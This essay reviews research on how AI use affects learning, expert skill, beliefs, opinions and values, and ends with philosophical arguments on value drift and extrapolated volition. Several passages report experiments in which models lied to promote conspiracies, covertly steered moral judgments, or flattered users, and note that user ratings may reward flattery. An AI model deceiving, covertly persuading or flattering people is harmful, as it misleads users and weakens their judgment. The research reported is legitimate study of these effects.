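When the researchers asked the plain chatbot for an answer, it was right only 51 per cent of the time, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. Students might have learned its mistakes, but the researchers concluded that the main problem was students asking for answers instead of working them out. Where the chatbot's reasoning on a practice problem was usually wrong, students did not do clearly worse on the matching exam problem than expected from its other errors.

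A newer experiment makes errors an even less likely explanation. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, asked adults to solve fraction problems and gave some participants a GPT-5 assistant that already had the correct solutions. After about a dozen problems the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone solved three more alone. People who had used it got 57 per cent of these right, compared with 74 per cent in the control group.

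That gap is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but the AI group had GPT-5, which made it easy to solve enough of them. This removed 26 per cent of the control group and only 3 per cent of the AI group, so the control group lost more of its weaker members. The researchers then repeated the experiment, using a test beforehand to decide whom to exclude, and analysed 585 people. The gap shrank to 71 per cent for the AI group against 77 for the control group. The AI group also skipped more problems in both experiments, but in the second the difference could easily be due to chance.

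In the repeat experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mostly asked for answers, and these people scored 65 per cent once they were on their own. Those who had asked for hints or explanations scored 76 per cent, about the same as the control group. But people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so this doesn't show that asking for hints is harmless. Those who said they hadn't used it at all scored 89 per cent, 12 points more than the control group, although neither group had any help from AI. These non-users were probably keener or better at fractions, even though the short test beforehand showed no clear difference.

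The control group did better because they got more practice and saw the solution whenever they made a mistake, not because the others forgot fractions in fifteen minutes. To find out whether such a difference lasts, researchers have to test people again later. In a 2025 study by André Barcaui, 120 undergraduates studied a topic, some of them with ChatGPT. In a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group got 57.5 per cent right and the others 68.5 per cent, though about 30 per cent of the students didn't take the test.

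### Learning a new tool at work

People often have to learn something new while finishing a task at work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone had 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI.

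The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, although Shen and Tamkin report 17 per cent. With so few people, the true gap could be from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The AI group wasn't clearly faster, because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But all 26 people in that group finished both tasks, while four in the other group ran out of time.

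The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, so they got more practice. Being worse at finding errors matters more than forgetting a command, since someone who supervises code written by AI has to notice when it is wrong.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant. Four people who let it write everything averaged 39 per cent on the quiz, and four who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code averaged 24 per cent. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65 per cent and were nearly as fast as those who delegated everything. These groups are tiny, and people again chose their own approach. The results suggest that asking only about concepts is a good way to use AI while learning, but a study that assigns people to this approach at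 random is still needed.

Such experiments may become difficult to run. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 25 to 35 per cent of participants used AI after being told not to. When people in a control group secretly use AI, any harm from AI looks smaller than it is.

### Losing a skill one already had

Students and programmers who learn less with AI have not lost a skill, because they never had it. Researchers need to follow experts to find evidence of skill loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors who had used AI became worse at working without it.

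In that study, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at colonoscopies in four Polish centres that had begun using software to highlight possible growths on the screen. They measured how often doctors working without the software found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the centres introduced the software, the 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent). In the three months after, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 per cent). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

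The confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the patients examined later may have been younger or healthier, in which case doctors would have found fewer adenomas without being any less skilled. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences they could measure and the fall remained, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out unrecorded differences or a seasonal change. Comparing the results with clinics that never introduced the software would have helped. If the detection rate at those clinics had fallen by four points over the same months, for example, AI could account for only two of the six points.

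Experience with AI may also affect trainees differently from experts. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with such software did better in later independent colonoscopies than doctors who trained without it. The study included only six doctors, so one talented trainee could have accounted for much of the difference.

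The study that did most to spread the fear of mental decline is weaker than the school or programming experiment. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to write essays over several months and recorded electrical activity from their scalps. A third of them used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine, and the rest had no help. The recordings suggested that brain regions worked together least in the ChatGPT group, whose members were also worst at quoting from their own essays. Kosmyna and colleagues called the supposed harm "cognitive debt", a metaphor that *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) traces to software engineering, where programmers who release immature code to save time may have to spend more time on it later.

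Weak brain activity while ChatGPT does the writing is not evidence of lost ability. Only the last session tested people without their usual tool. Eighteen people took part, some switching from ChatGPT to no help and others the opposite way. Those who gave up ChatGPT still showed some signs of low engagement. But Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, note that everyone in this session was writing on familiar topics, and that no group wrote on a familiar topic with the same tool as before. So the effect of switching can't be separated from the effect of repetition.

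Stanković and colleagues also calculate that the study needed about 159 people. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical analyses of the recordings, and with the usual threshold about 50 of these would look significant even if ChatGPT had no effect. They corrected for this in some cases, but didn't explain clearly when or how. The search-engine group quoted their essays as well as the people who had no help, which suggests using a tool doesn't by itself weaken memory. A simpler explanation for the ChatGPT group's poor quoting is that they hadn't written all the sentences.

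### People who improved

Other experiments have found that people scored higher unaided after learning with AI. An early one, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, tested 274 people on mathematics. Scores rose by 17 per cent among those who got hints written by ChatGPT and by less than 2 per cent among those who got no help.

Longer trials have had good results too. In a 2025 trial in Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues offered students six weeks of after-school English lessons with a GPT-4 assistant and a teacher. Those students scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than students who weren't offered the lessons. Some of this gain must come from the extra teaching, which the control group didn't get. In a harder test in 2025, Gregory Kestin and colleagues compared a carefully designed AI tutor with a well-taught physics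 class at Harvard. Students learned more from the tutor, in less time, but the researchers tested them straight after the lesson.

In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues report a five-month trial in 2025 with students learning to program at ten high schools in Taipei. Every student had a chatbot that held back answers until they had made a real attempt. For half of them, a program also chose the difficulty of the next problem based on their attempts and their conversations with the chatbot. The others worked through a fixed sequence. Among the 770 students analyzed, those with the adaptive sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. Chung and colleagues mention estimates that equate this with six to nine months of schooling, but it would move an average student only from the 50th percentile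 to about the 56th. The trial shows that the design of an AI tutor matters, but because every student had the chatbot, it doesn't show whether they would have learned more without it.

Professional Go players are the best example of experts who got better. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and within a few years any professional could study with a superhuman program. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a program to estimate the player's chance of winning and compared it with the chance if the player had made the program's preferred move. The quality of play had hardly changed for decades, then rose after the programs arrived. Players also made more moves that nobody had tried before, and these were better than earlier novelties.

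The players could not consult a program during a game, so this tests what they could do alone. It is another before-and-after comparison, but it includes more than sixty years of earlier games, so the improvement is much harder to attribute to a passing trend than a fall between two three-month periods. Memorisation may explain part of the improvement, though a player who has memorised a better opening still plays better without the machine. In a later study of about 750,000 moves, Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found the largest gains early in the game, where players can learn good sequences by heart.

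Go players use the programs in a way that suits learning. They choose a move in a real game, find out afterwards what a stronger player would have done, and then have to play the next game without the program. The Turkish students with the plain chatbot could get answers before trying the problems themselves, and the answers were wrong about half the time.

### Years of ordinary use

Most trials are too short to show what years of everyday use would do. Chung and colleagues describe a review of 44 studies of ChatGPT and learning, 31 of which lasted eight weeks or less. Records of everyday use cover longer periods and many more people, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that these records show how people use their existing abilities and reveal little about whether people are acquiring new ones.

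A few researchers have compared practice records from before and after chatbots appeared. *PAUSE* (2026) analyzes 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests. Nobody assigned these students to use ChatGPT, so other changes during those years may have contributed.

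*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Among most users, those whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly. This was not true of users who also appeared on the rosters of two elite competitions. Among newer users who reached one of these, those whose practice shifted more towards signs of AI use even did better when AI was banned. Perhaps strong programmers know how to learn from AI. The paper offers another explanation, that people who learned from AI qualify for contests that ban it, while people who let it do their practice don't. If so, the elite group looks unharmed partly because the people AI harmed didn't qualify.

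### What people report about their own thinking

Surveys reach people in ordinary jobs, which trials rarely do. Michael Gerlich (2025) studied 666 people and found that those who used AI more tended to score lower on critical thinking, especially if they were young. The data were consistent with cognitive offloading linking the two. But people who dislike hard thinking may use AI more, which would produce the same correlation even if AI had no effect on them. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* describes a proposed cycle in which students who delegate become less able to work alone and so delegate even more. A single survey can't distinguish this from the simpler possibility that weaker students delegate more from the start.

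In another 2025 survey, by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, office workers reported that they put less effort into critical thinking when they used AI. Most tools are meant to save effort, so this isn't evidence that the workers had become worse at thinking when they tried.

People are also unreliable judges of what they have learned. In the Turkish experiment, students with the plain chatbot learned less than the others but didn't think they had. Those with the tutoring chatbot wrongly believed they had done better in the exam. Shen and Tamkin's programmers judged better, since the group without AI correctly reported learning more. Surveys are therefore most useful for finding out which tasks people hand over to AI and what they have stopped checking, so that researchers know which skills to test.

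### The comparison with calculators

Many people would reply that losing a skill doesn't matter if the tool is always there. Few adults still do long division by hand, and hardly anyone minds. Calculators also did less damage than people feared. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies and found that students who used calculators alongside normal lessons generally got better at arithmetic on paper. In fourth grade, however, when children are about nine or ten and still learning the basic methods, heavy calculator use seemed to hold them back.

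A calculator almost never makes a mistake, and its user can catch most typing errors with a rough estimate. Someone who multiplies 312 by 48 and sees 149,760 can tell it's wrong, because 300 × 50 is only 15,000. This check doesn't require long multiplication, so a person can forget that method and still use the calculator safely, though forgetting how to estimate would be a more serious loss.

How much a lost skill matters depends on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose an AI gives 10 wrong answers in 100 and an experienced user catches 6 of them, leaving 4. If after years of relying on it she catches only 3, 7 errors remain, nearly twice as many. With a tool that is wrong once in 10,000 answers, the same decline would add 3 errors in every 100,000 answers, which few people would notice. And if she used to make 20 errors in 100 on her own, she is still better off with the less reliable AI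 than she was without it. So the reply about calculators is partly right even for imperfect tools. She loses the extra accuracy that came from checking the AI herself, and this loss matters less as AI improves.

But some errors are much harder to catch than others. If a chatbot solves an equation, even someone who can't solve equations can check the answer by substituting it. A programmer can run tests on code, but tests find only the faults somebody thought to test for. Beyond that, she needs the debugging skill that Shen and Tamkin's AI users failed to develop. In a colonoscopy, a doctor can look closely at anything the software highlights. If the software misses an adenoma, the doctor has to spot it unaided, and that skill seems to have declined in Poland. Even people who have the skill to catch an error may not use it, as cognitive surrender shows.

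A reliable tool may also stop working when its user most needs it. An autopilot flies well in normal conditions but can hand control back to the pilot in an emergency. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* notes that the American aviation regulator has recommended that pilots use autopilot less so they can still fly when it fails. Similarly, a hospital could schedule some colonoscopies without the software to keep doctors in practice and find out whether their unaided detection rate is falling.

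## Studies of how AI changes opinions and moral judgments

When AI changes what people think or care about, there is often no right answer to compare with, unlike when a hospital tests whether its doctors can still spot adenomas without the software. Researchers can measure whether a change has happened, but they also need to know what kind of change it is.

Suppose a woman supports a new tram line. If she learns that it will cost twice what she thought, she has corrected a factual belief. If she turns against the line, she has changed an opinion. If she comes to care less about her town and more about her own income, she has changed a value. She could turn against the tram without changing her values if she thinks the money would do the town more good elsewhere.

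### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether AI could correct factual beliefs that people hold stubbornly. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. A control group talked to the AI about something else. Belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, equivalent to a drop from 80 to about 64 on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect was still there two months later. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the AI's checked claims as true.

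The journal Science later warned readers about the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan writes that the researchers had applied their rules for screening participants inconsistently and that a programming error had added stray rows to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. The main analysis now covers 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the average reduction is still about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

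Later experiments suggest that the facts and arguments matter more than who delivers them. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people, and the effect persisted in most of them. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, with 955 people, found that the conversations also worked when participants thought the AI was human. The method also works on theories too new to have decades of published rebuttals. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 Americans in which a chatbot countered theories that were still forming shortly after the 2024 attempt on Donald Trump's life and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk.

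Correcting a person's beliefs can also change their opinions. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet talk to people who believed such theories. Participants then believed the theories less, and those who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews came to view them more favourably.

But AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers gave several advanced models permission to lie. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. People who had been argued into a theory rated the AI as more informative than did those who had been argued out of one, and they came away trusting AI more.

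Some results were reassuring. Debunking produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments. Telling a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. These safeguards all depend on the developer or on someone stepping in afterwards. The participants' own judgment gave them little protection, as in Shaw and Nave's study, where the assistant was wrong on purpose.

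### Writing with an opinionated assistant

An AI system can shift opinions without arguing for anything. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write about whether social media is good for society, with an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had set the assistant to favour one side. Both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards moved towards that side. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased.

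Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two further experiments, with 2,582 people in all, for *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026. People's opinions again moved towards the assistant's position. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that telling people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect. Writing with the assistant also moved opinions more than simply reading the same suggestions. This may be because people work out what they think partly from what they have written.

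Both projects measured opinions immediately after the writing task. Someone who writes one essay with a biased assistant may return to their old view within days. Nobody has tested what happens to the opinions of people who use one for every e-mail they write.

### Persuasion contests

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured opinions for longer and compared AI with people who persuade for a living. In three of the four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's side, compared with people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

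| Persuader | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The researchers helped the human side as much as they could. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues and were paid to research them. Their coaching consisted of eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching improved their results by only 1 point, which could be due to chance.

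The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

The number of claims in a group of conversations predicted how persuasive the group was better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was giving them false information. A large shift in opinion therefore doesn't show that someone has learned something true. They may have, since some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, but others were far less accurate.

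In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm with years of experience raising money for the charity increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by about 21 pence.

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 people replied, usually about ten months after their conversation. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers offered participants in the donation experiment a new bonus after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what participants donated.

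The timing of a follow-up matters a great deal. If the AI's effect faded at a constant rate over ten months, the shift remaining after two months would be

12.9 × (1.9 ÷ 12.9)^(2/10) ≈ 8.8 points,

or about two thirds of the original effect. A researcher who stopped at two months, as Costello and colleagues did, would have seen a large and apparently lasting change. So it isn't safe to conclude that corrected beliefs last longer than changed opinions until somebody follows both for the same time.

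These experiments are also better evidence about AI as a campaigner than as an adviser. The models were told to persuade, and the participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers. A person who uses an assistant to think about a policy would usually face less pressure, but might return to the subject many times. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

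### Assistants that agree too much

An assistant can also distort someone's judgment by telling them what they want to hear. Myra Cheng and colleagues compared flattering and less flattering models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). People who discussed a quarrel with the flattering model became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to try to resolve it.

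The flattering model was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may explain the result. For example, a man who has snapped at his sister has less reason to call her if he hears only about his own stress. Participants still trusted the flattering model more, thought its answers were better, and were more inclined to use it again.

The study found changes in people's opinions about one quarrel and in what they intended to do about it. People often fail to apologise when they intend to, or apologise after refusing to, so the effect on relationships could be smaller or larger than the effect on what people said. The results do show that users' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether an assistant has helped them see a conflict clearly.

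### Moral advice

A moral judgment about a particular case is closer to a person's values than an opinion about a tax, though it is still only about that case. In 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues showed people advice from ChatGPT on whether to sacrifice one life to save five. Some of the advice was for the sacrifice and some against it, and people's own answers tended to match the advice they saw.

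Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether a chatbot's influence on moral judgments lasts. In Hong Kong, 53 people used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their minds. It argued for leniency if they had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. For four other scenarios, a different chatbot kept to topics unrelated to morality.

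Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7. Ratings of the other scenarios hardly changed. The differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant, although Teng and colleagues say the effect grew over the two weeks.

The design has a weakness, because the chatbot always argued towards the middle, and high and low ratings tend to move that way when people repeat them, even if nobody argues with them. Someone who would usually give a scenario 7 may give it 8 one day, and will probably be closer to 7 the next time. This drift would look like persuasion. The comparison scenarios don't rule it out, because their average rating was already near the middle, where upward and downward drift cancel. Teng and colleagues report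 that further analyses excluded this explanation, though choosing the direction of the argument at random would have been simpler.

The title is also broader than what the experiment measured. Participants became more lenient or stricter about the scenarios they had discussed, but the severity of the punishment they wanted for the wrongdoer mostly stayed the same, and the experiment didn't test whether they judged new cases differently. Someone may decide that one manager had a decent excuse and still care as much about fairness as before.

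### A brief shift in priorities

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measured people's values with a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who treats values as goals that people apply across many situations and that compete with one another. Of the 19 values it covers, some, such as achievement and independence, concern a person's own interests, and others, such as tradition and caring for others, concern relations with other people. Rahman and colleagues calculated a personal-focus score by subtracting the weight people gave to the social values from the weight they gave to the personal ones.

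Two hundred American adults wrote advice about three real dilemmas in which personal and social interests conflicted, and filled in the questionnaire after each. For the second dilemma only, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. The models were instructed to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. The other 50 instead read a fixed text of considerations that the same models had generated.

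Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a model shifted towards personal focus by 0.31 to 0.43 points, or about a third to a half of a standard deviation. Most of this shift came from giving more weight to their own success and influence. They did not report caring much less about others. After the third dilemma, which everyone faced without AI, the groups differed by less than 0.1 points, which was no longer statistically significant.

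The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so some of the effect may come from thinking about the dilemma for longer. The effect was gone within one task. The experiment changed the values on people's minds at that moment, which depend on what they have just been doing, rather than their general priorities, which normally change over years. That could still matter to someone who accepts a job in another city while the effect lasts, but it isn't evidence that AI changes what people care about in the long run.

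### A million and a half conversations

In experiments, researchers choose the topic and tell the AI how to behave. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined ordinary use, in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude, and the study used Claude models to classify the conversations.

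The researchers call people disempowered if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what somebody valued before the conversation, so they mainly measured the potential for each of these:

- Reality distortion: the AI confirms or encourages false beliefs, for example that the user is the target of a government plot.
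- Value judgment distortion: the user hands moral judgments to the AI, for example by asking it whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion: the user hands over decisions or actions that should express their values, such as what to write to a partner.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations where none of this was likely, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe in each category. The most common severe rating was for reality distortion potential, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgments and actions were lower but still above one in 10,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

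More than 95 per cent of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Rating errors matter most for rare cases. The classifier rated 76 in every 100,000 conversations as severe, and more than half of those would be false alarms if it wrongly rated just 40 in 100,000 as severe. The screening also removed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, so it could have missed some cases. The rates are therefore rough, though they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for severe cases to be common.

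The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and often to have acted on them. In 0.018 per cent, they had taken actions that didn't fit their values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers detected no case in which a user's value judgment had become distorted. But they could recognise such a case only if the user came back and expressed regret, which someone whose values had really changed would have no reason to do.

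A separate set of conversations, which users submitted with feedback, covers late 2024 to late 2025. Moderate and severe cases became more common over that year, perhaps because different people were giving feedback. Users gave those cases a thumbs-up more often than average, which fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that people prefer the assistant that flatters them. Developers use such ratings to train models, so they could be rewarding the behaviour that Sharma and colleagues worry about.

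### Whether everyone will think alike

If millions of people consult a few similar models, even small influences could make a population's opinions more alike. Liwei Jiang and colleagues argued in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that different language models give strikingly similar answers even to open-ended requests, and that this is a long-term threat to human creativity. In their best-known example, models asked for a metaphor about time gave answers that fell into just two groups.

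Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, analysed that example in several ways and did not find two groups. They also object that Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests. Two poems about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, even if they were written independently. Some similarity remains after allowing for this, but changing the wording of the prompt reliably made answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

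Even if models give similar answers, their users may not become more alike. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people who talked to the three models moved in the same direction, but their values and written advice did not become detectably more similar.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues propose a way similarity could build up over time. They define lock-in as a population becoming stuck in confident false beliefs because of a feedback loop, in which models learn from what people write and people learn from the models. Each treats the other's opinion as independent evidence, even though that opinion is partly derived from its own.

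Suppose everyone in a town is 60 per cent sure of some claim, and a model trained on their writing is also 60 per cent sure. These are odds of 1.5 to 1. If people mistakenly treat the model's opinion as fresh evidence, they multiply their odds by 1.5 and get 2.25 to 1, or 69 per cent. The next model, trained on what they write now, is also 69 per cent sure. If people make the same mistake again, their odds become 2.25 × 2.25 ≈ 5 to 1, or about 84 per cent. After one more round they are about 96 per cent sure, although nobody has learned anything new about the claim.

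Lock-in requires both a feedback loop and too much trust in the model. The town would avoid it if people gave the model's opinion no more weight than it deserved. Qiu and colleagues showed in simulations that the two conditions together can reduce the variety of opinions. They then looked for signs of this in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and found that the variety of concepts fell when new versions of ChatGPT's model came out.

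They say this only partly supports their hypothesis, and the support is fairly weak. A new version of the chatbot may attract different users, or existing users may learn what it does well and ask for more of that. Less variety in what people discuss with a chatbot also doesn't show that they hold confident false beliefs, which the study did not measure. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has yet observed a whole cycle, in which a model's opinion spreads among its users and then, through their writing, makes the next model more confident.

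### Change over years

No study has yet measured whether using AI changes people's values over years. Most of the experiments in this section involved a single conversation or writing task, and the longest follow-up measured opinions on British policy after about ten months. Researchers therefore don't know how often AI causes value drift, a change in what someone cares about that they did not choose and might not have accepted beforehand.

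A slow change would be easy to miss. If regular use of AI moved people towards personal focus by 0.05 points a year on Rahman and colleagues' scale, the change over ten years would be 0.5 points, more than any of the brief shifts they found. But individuals' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.84 points, so a researcher comparing users with non-users once would need about 4,400 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the first year's change.

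Finding suitable non-users for comparison would be harder still, because values also change with age, work and parenthood, and people who avoid AI probably differed from its users to begin with. Researchers could instead randomly assign people different assistants, such as one that tends to agree with them and one that asks them questions, and measure their values every year. This would show whether an assistant's design affects people's values, but not how those values would have changed without AI. Researchers would also need to ask people at the start which changes they would welcome, because questionnaire scores alone wouldn't show whether a change was value drift or one the person wanted.

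## Arguments over whether extended people would keep their values

The last step of the argument for reasoning with machines is that people would keep their own values. That step depends on which changes count as a loss, which philosophers disagree about. If researchers followed AI users for ten years and found that many had come to care about different things, those users might have lost their values or improved them.

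### Four meanings of keeping one's values

A person could keep her values in at least four senses:

- Stability: she cares about the same things as before, to about the same degree.
- Prior acceptance: if someone had told her about the change in advance, she would have accepted it.
- Later approval: now that she has changed, she is glad of it.
- Acceptable process: she changed in a way that she can accept, such as through honest argument rather than trickery.

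Nora, a hypothetical woman, eats meat and gives animals' pain hardly any weight. Over a year she reads about farming with an AI assistant, which finds studies, explains them and answers her objections. By the end she thinks a pig's pain matters nearly as much as a dog's, and she has stopped eating pork.

Nora's values have not been stable. She would not have accepted the change beforehand either, because in January she thought vegetarians were sentimental and did not want to become one. But she approves of the change now and thinks she used to be callous. Whether the process was acceptable depends on what evidence the assistant gave her. She has no reason to complain if it gave her the best evidence on both sides, but she would object if she found out that it had left out every study that pointed the other way.

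None of these tests is good enough alone. If values must stay stable, a selfish child who grows up to be kind has lost something. Requiring prior acceptance gives a veto to someone who may know as little as Nora did in January. Later approval is too easy to obtain, because people judge the change by the values it gave them. For example, a drug that made people indifferent to their friends might leave them content to be indifferent.

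An acceptable process seems the most important of the four, but it is hard to say which processes qualify. Even honest arguments can lead a person to different conclusions depending on which ones they hear first, and nobody has time to hear them all. Nora chose to read about farming without choosing to become a vegetarian, so it isn't clear whether her change counts as value drift.

### Errors people would want to correct

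Supporters of extension can point out that people's wishes often rest on mistakes. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has done what Fred asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B.

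In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it's because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve and has made up the rest. But Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a person who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by what he had planned. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, even though Fred wants to do it. On this view, an assistant that changed Fred's mind by helping him see his own motives would be protecting his values.

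Yudkowsky extended the idea to everyone, proposing that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. It would act only where these wishes agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, similarly limits the AI to doing what most existing people would predictably want.

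He also uses "distance" to mean how far an extrapolation has moved from the actual person. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained the point, as Fred would about the boxes. At a medium distance, the person would agree only after long education and argument, as Nora would. At a long distance, the person couldn't understand the conclusion at all. Yudkowsky thinks that people who want to help a friend should stay within a short distance, because they extrapolate badly and are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. In his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer.

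He also suggests that a powerful AI should treat distant extrapolations more as warnings than as instructions. Suppose our distant descendants have an 80 per cent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That is a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake today, but probably a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes we have. An assistant that followed this rule could warn Nora that she was likely to regret a decision, but would need her agreement before steering her towards a new way of life.

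*Coherent extrapolated dreaming* objects that the proposal lacks a theory of what makes something capable of becoming wise. This is a serious problem when a person's thinking is extended a long way. If Nora read and argued for a thousand years, she would certainly change, but nobody can say in general whether she would become wiser. More reasoning power wouldn't settle the question, since according to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis it can be combined with almost any goal. The objection has much less force when the extension only corrects a simple mistake, such as confusing one box with another.

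### The reversal test

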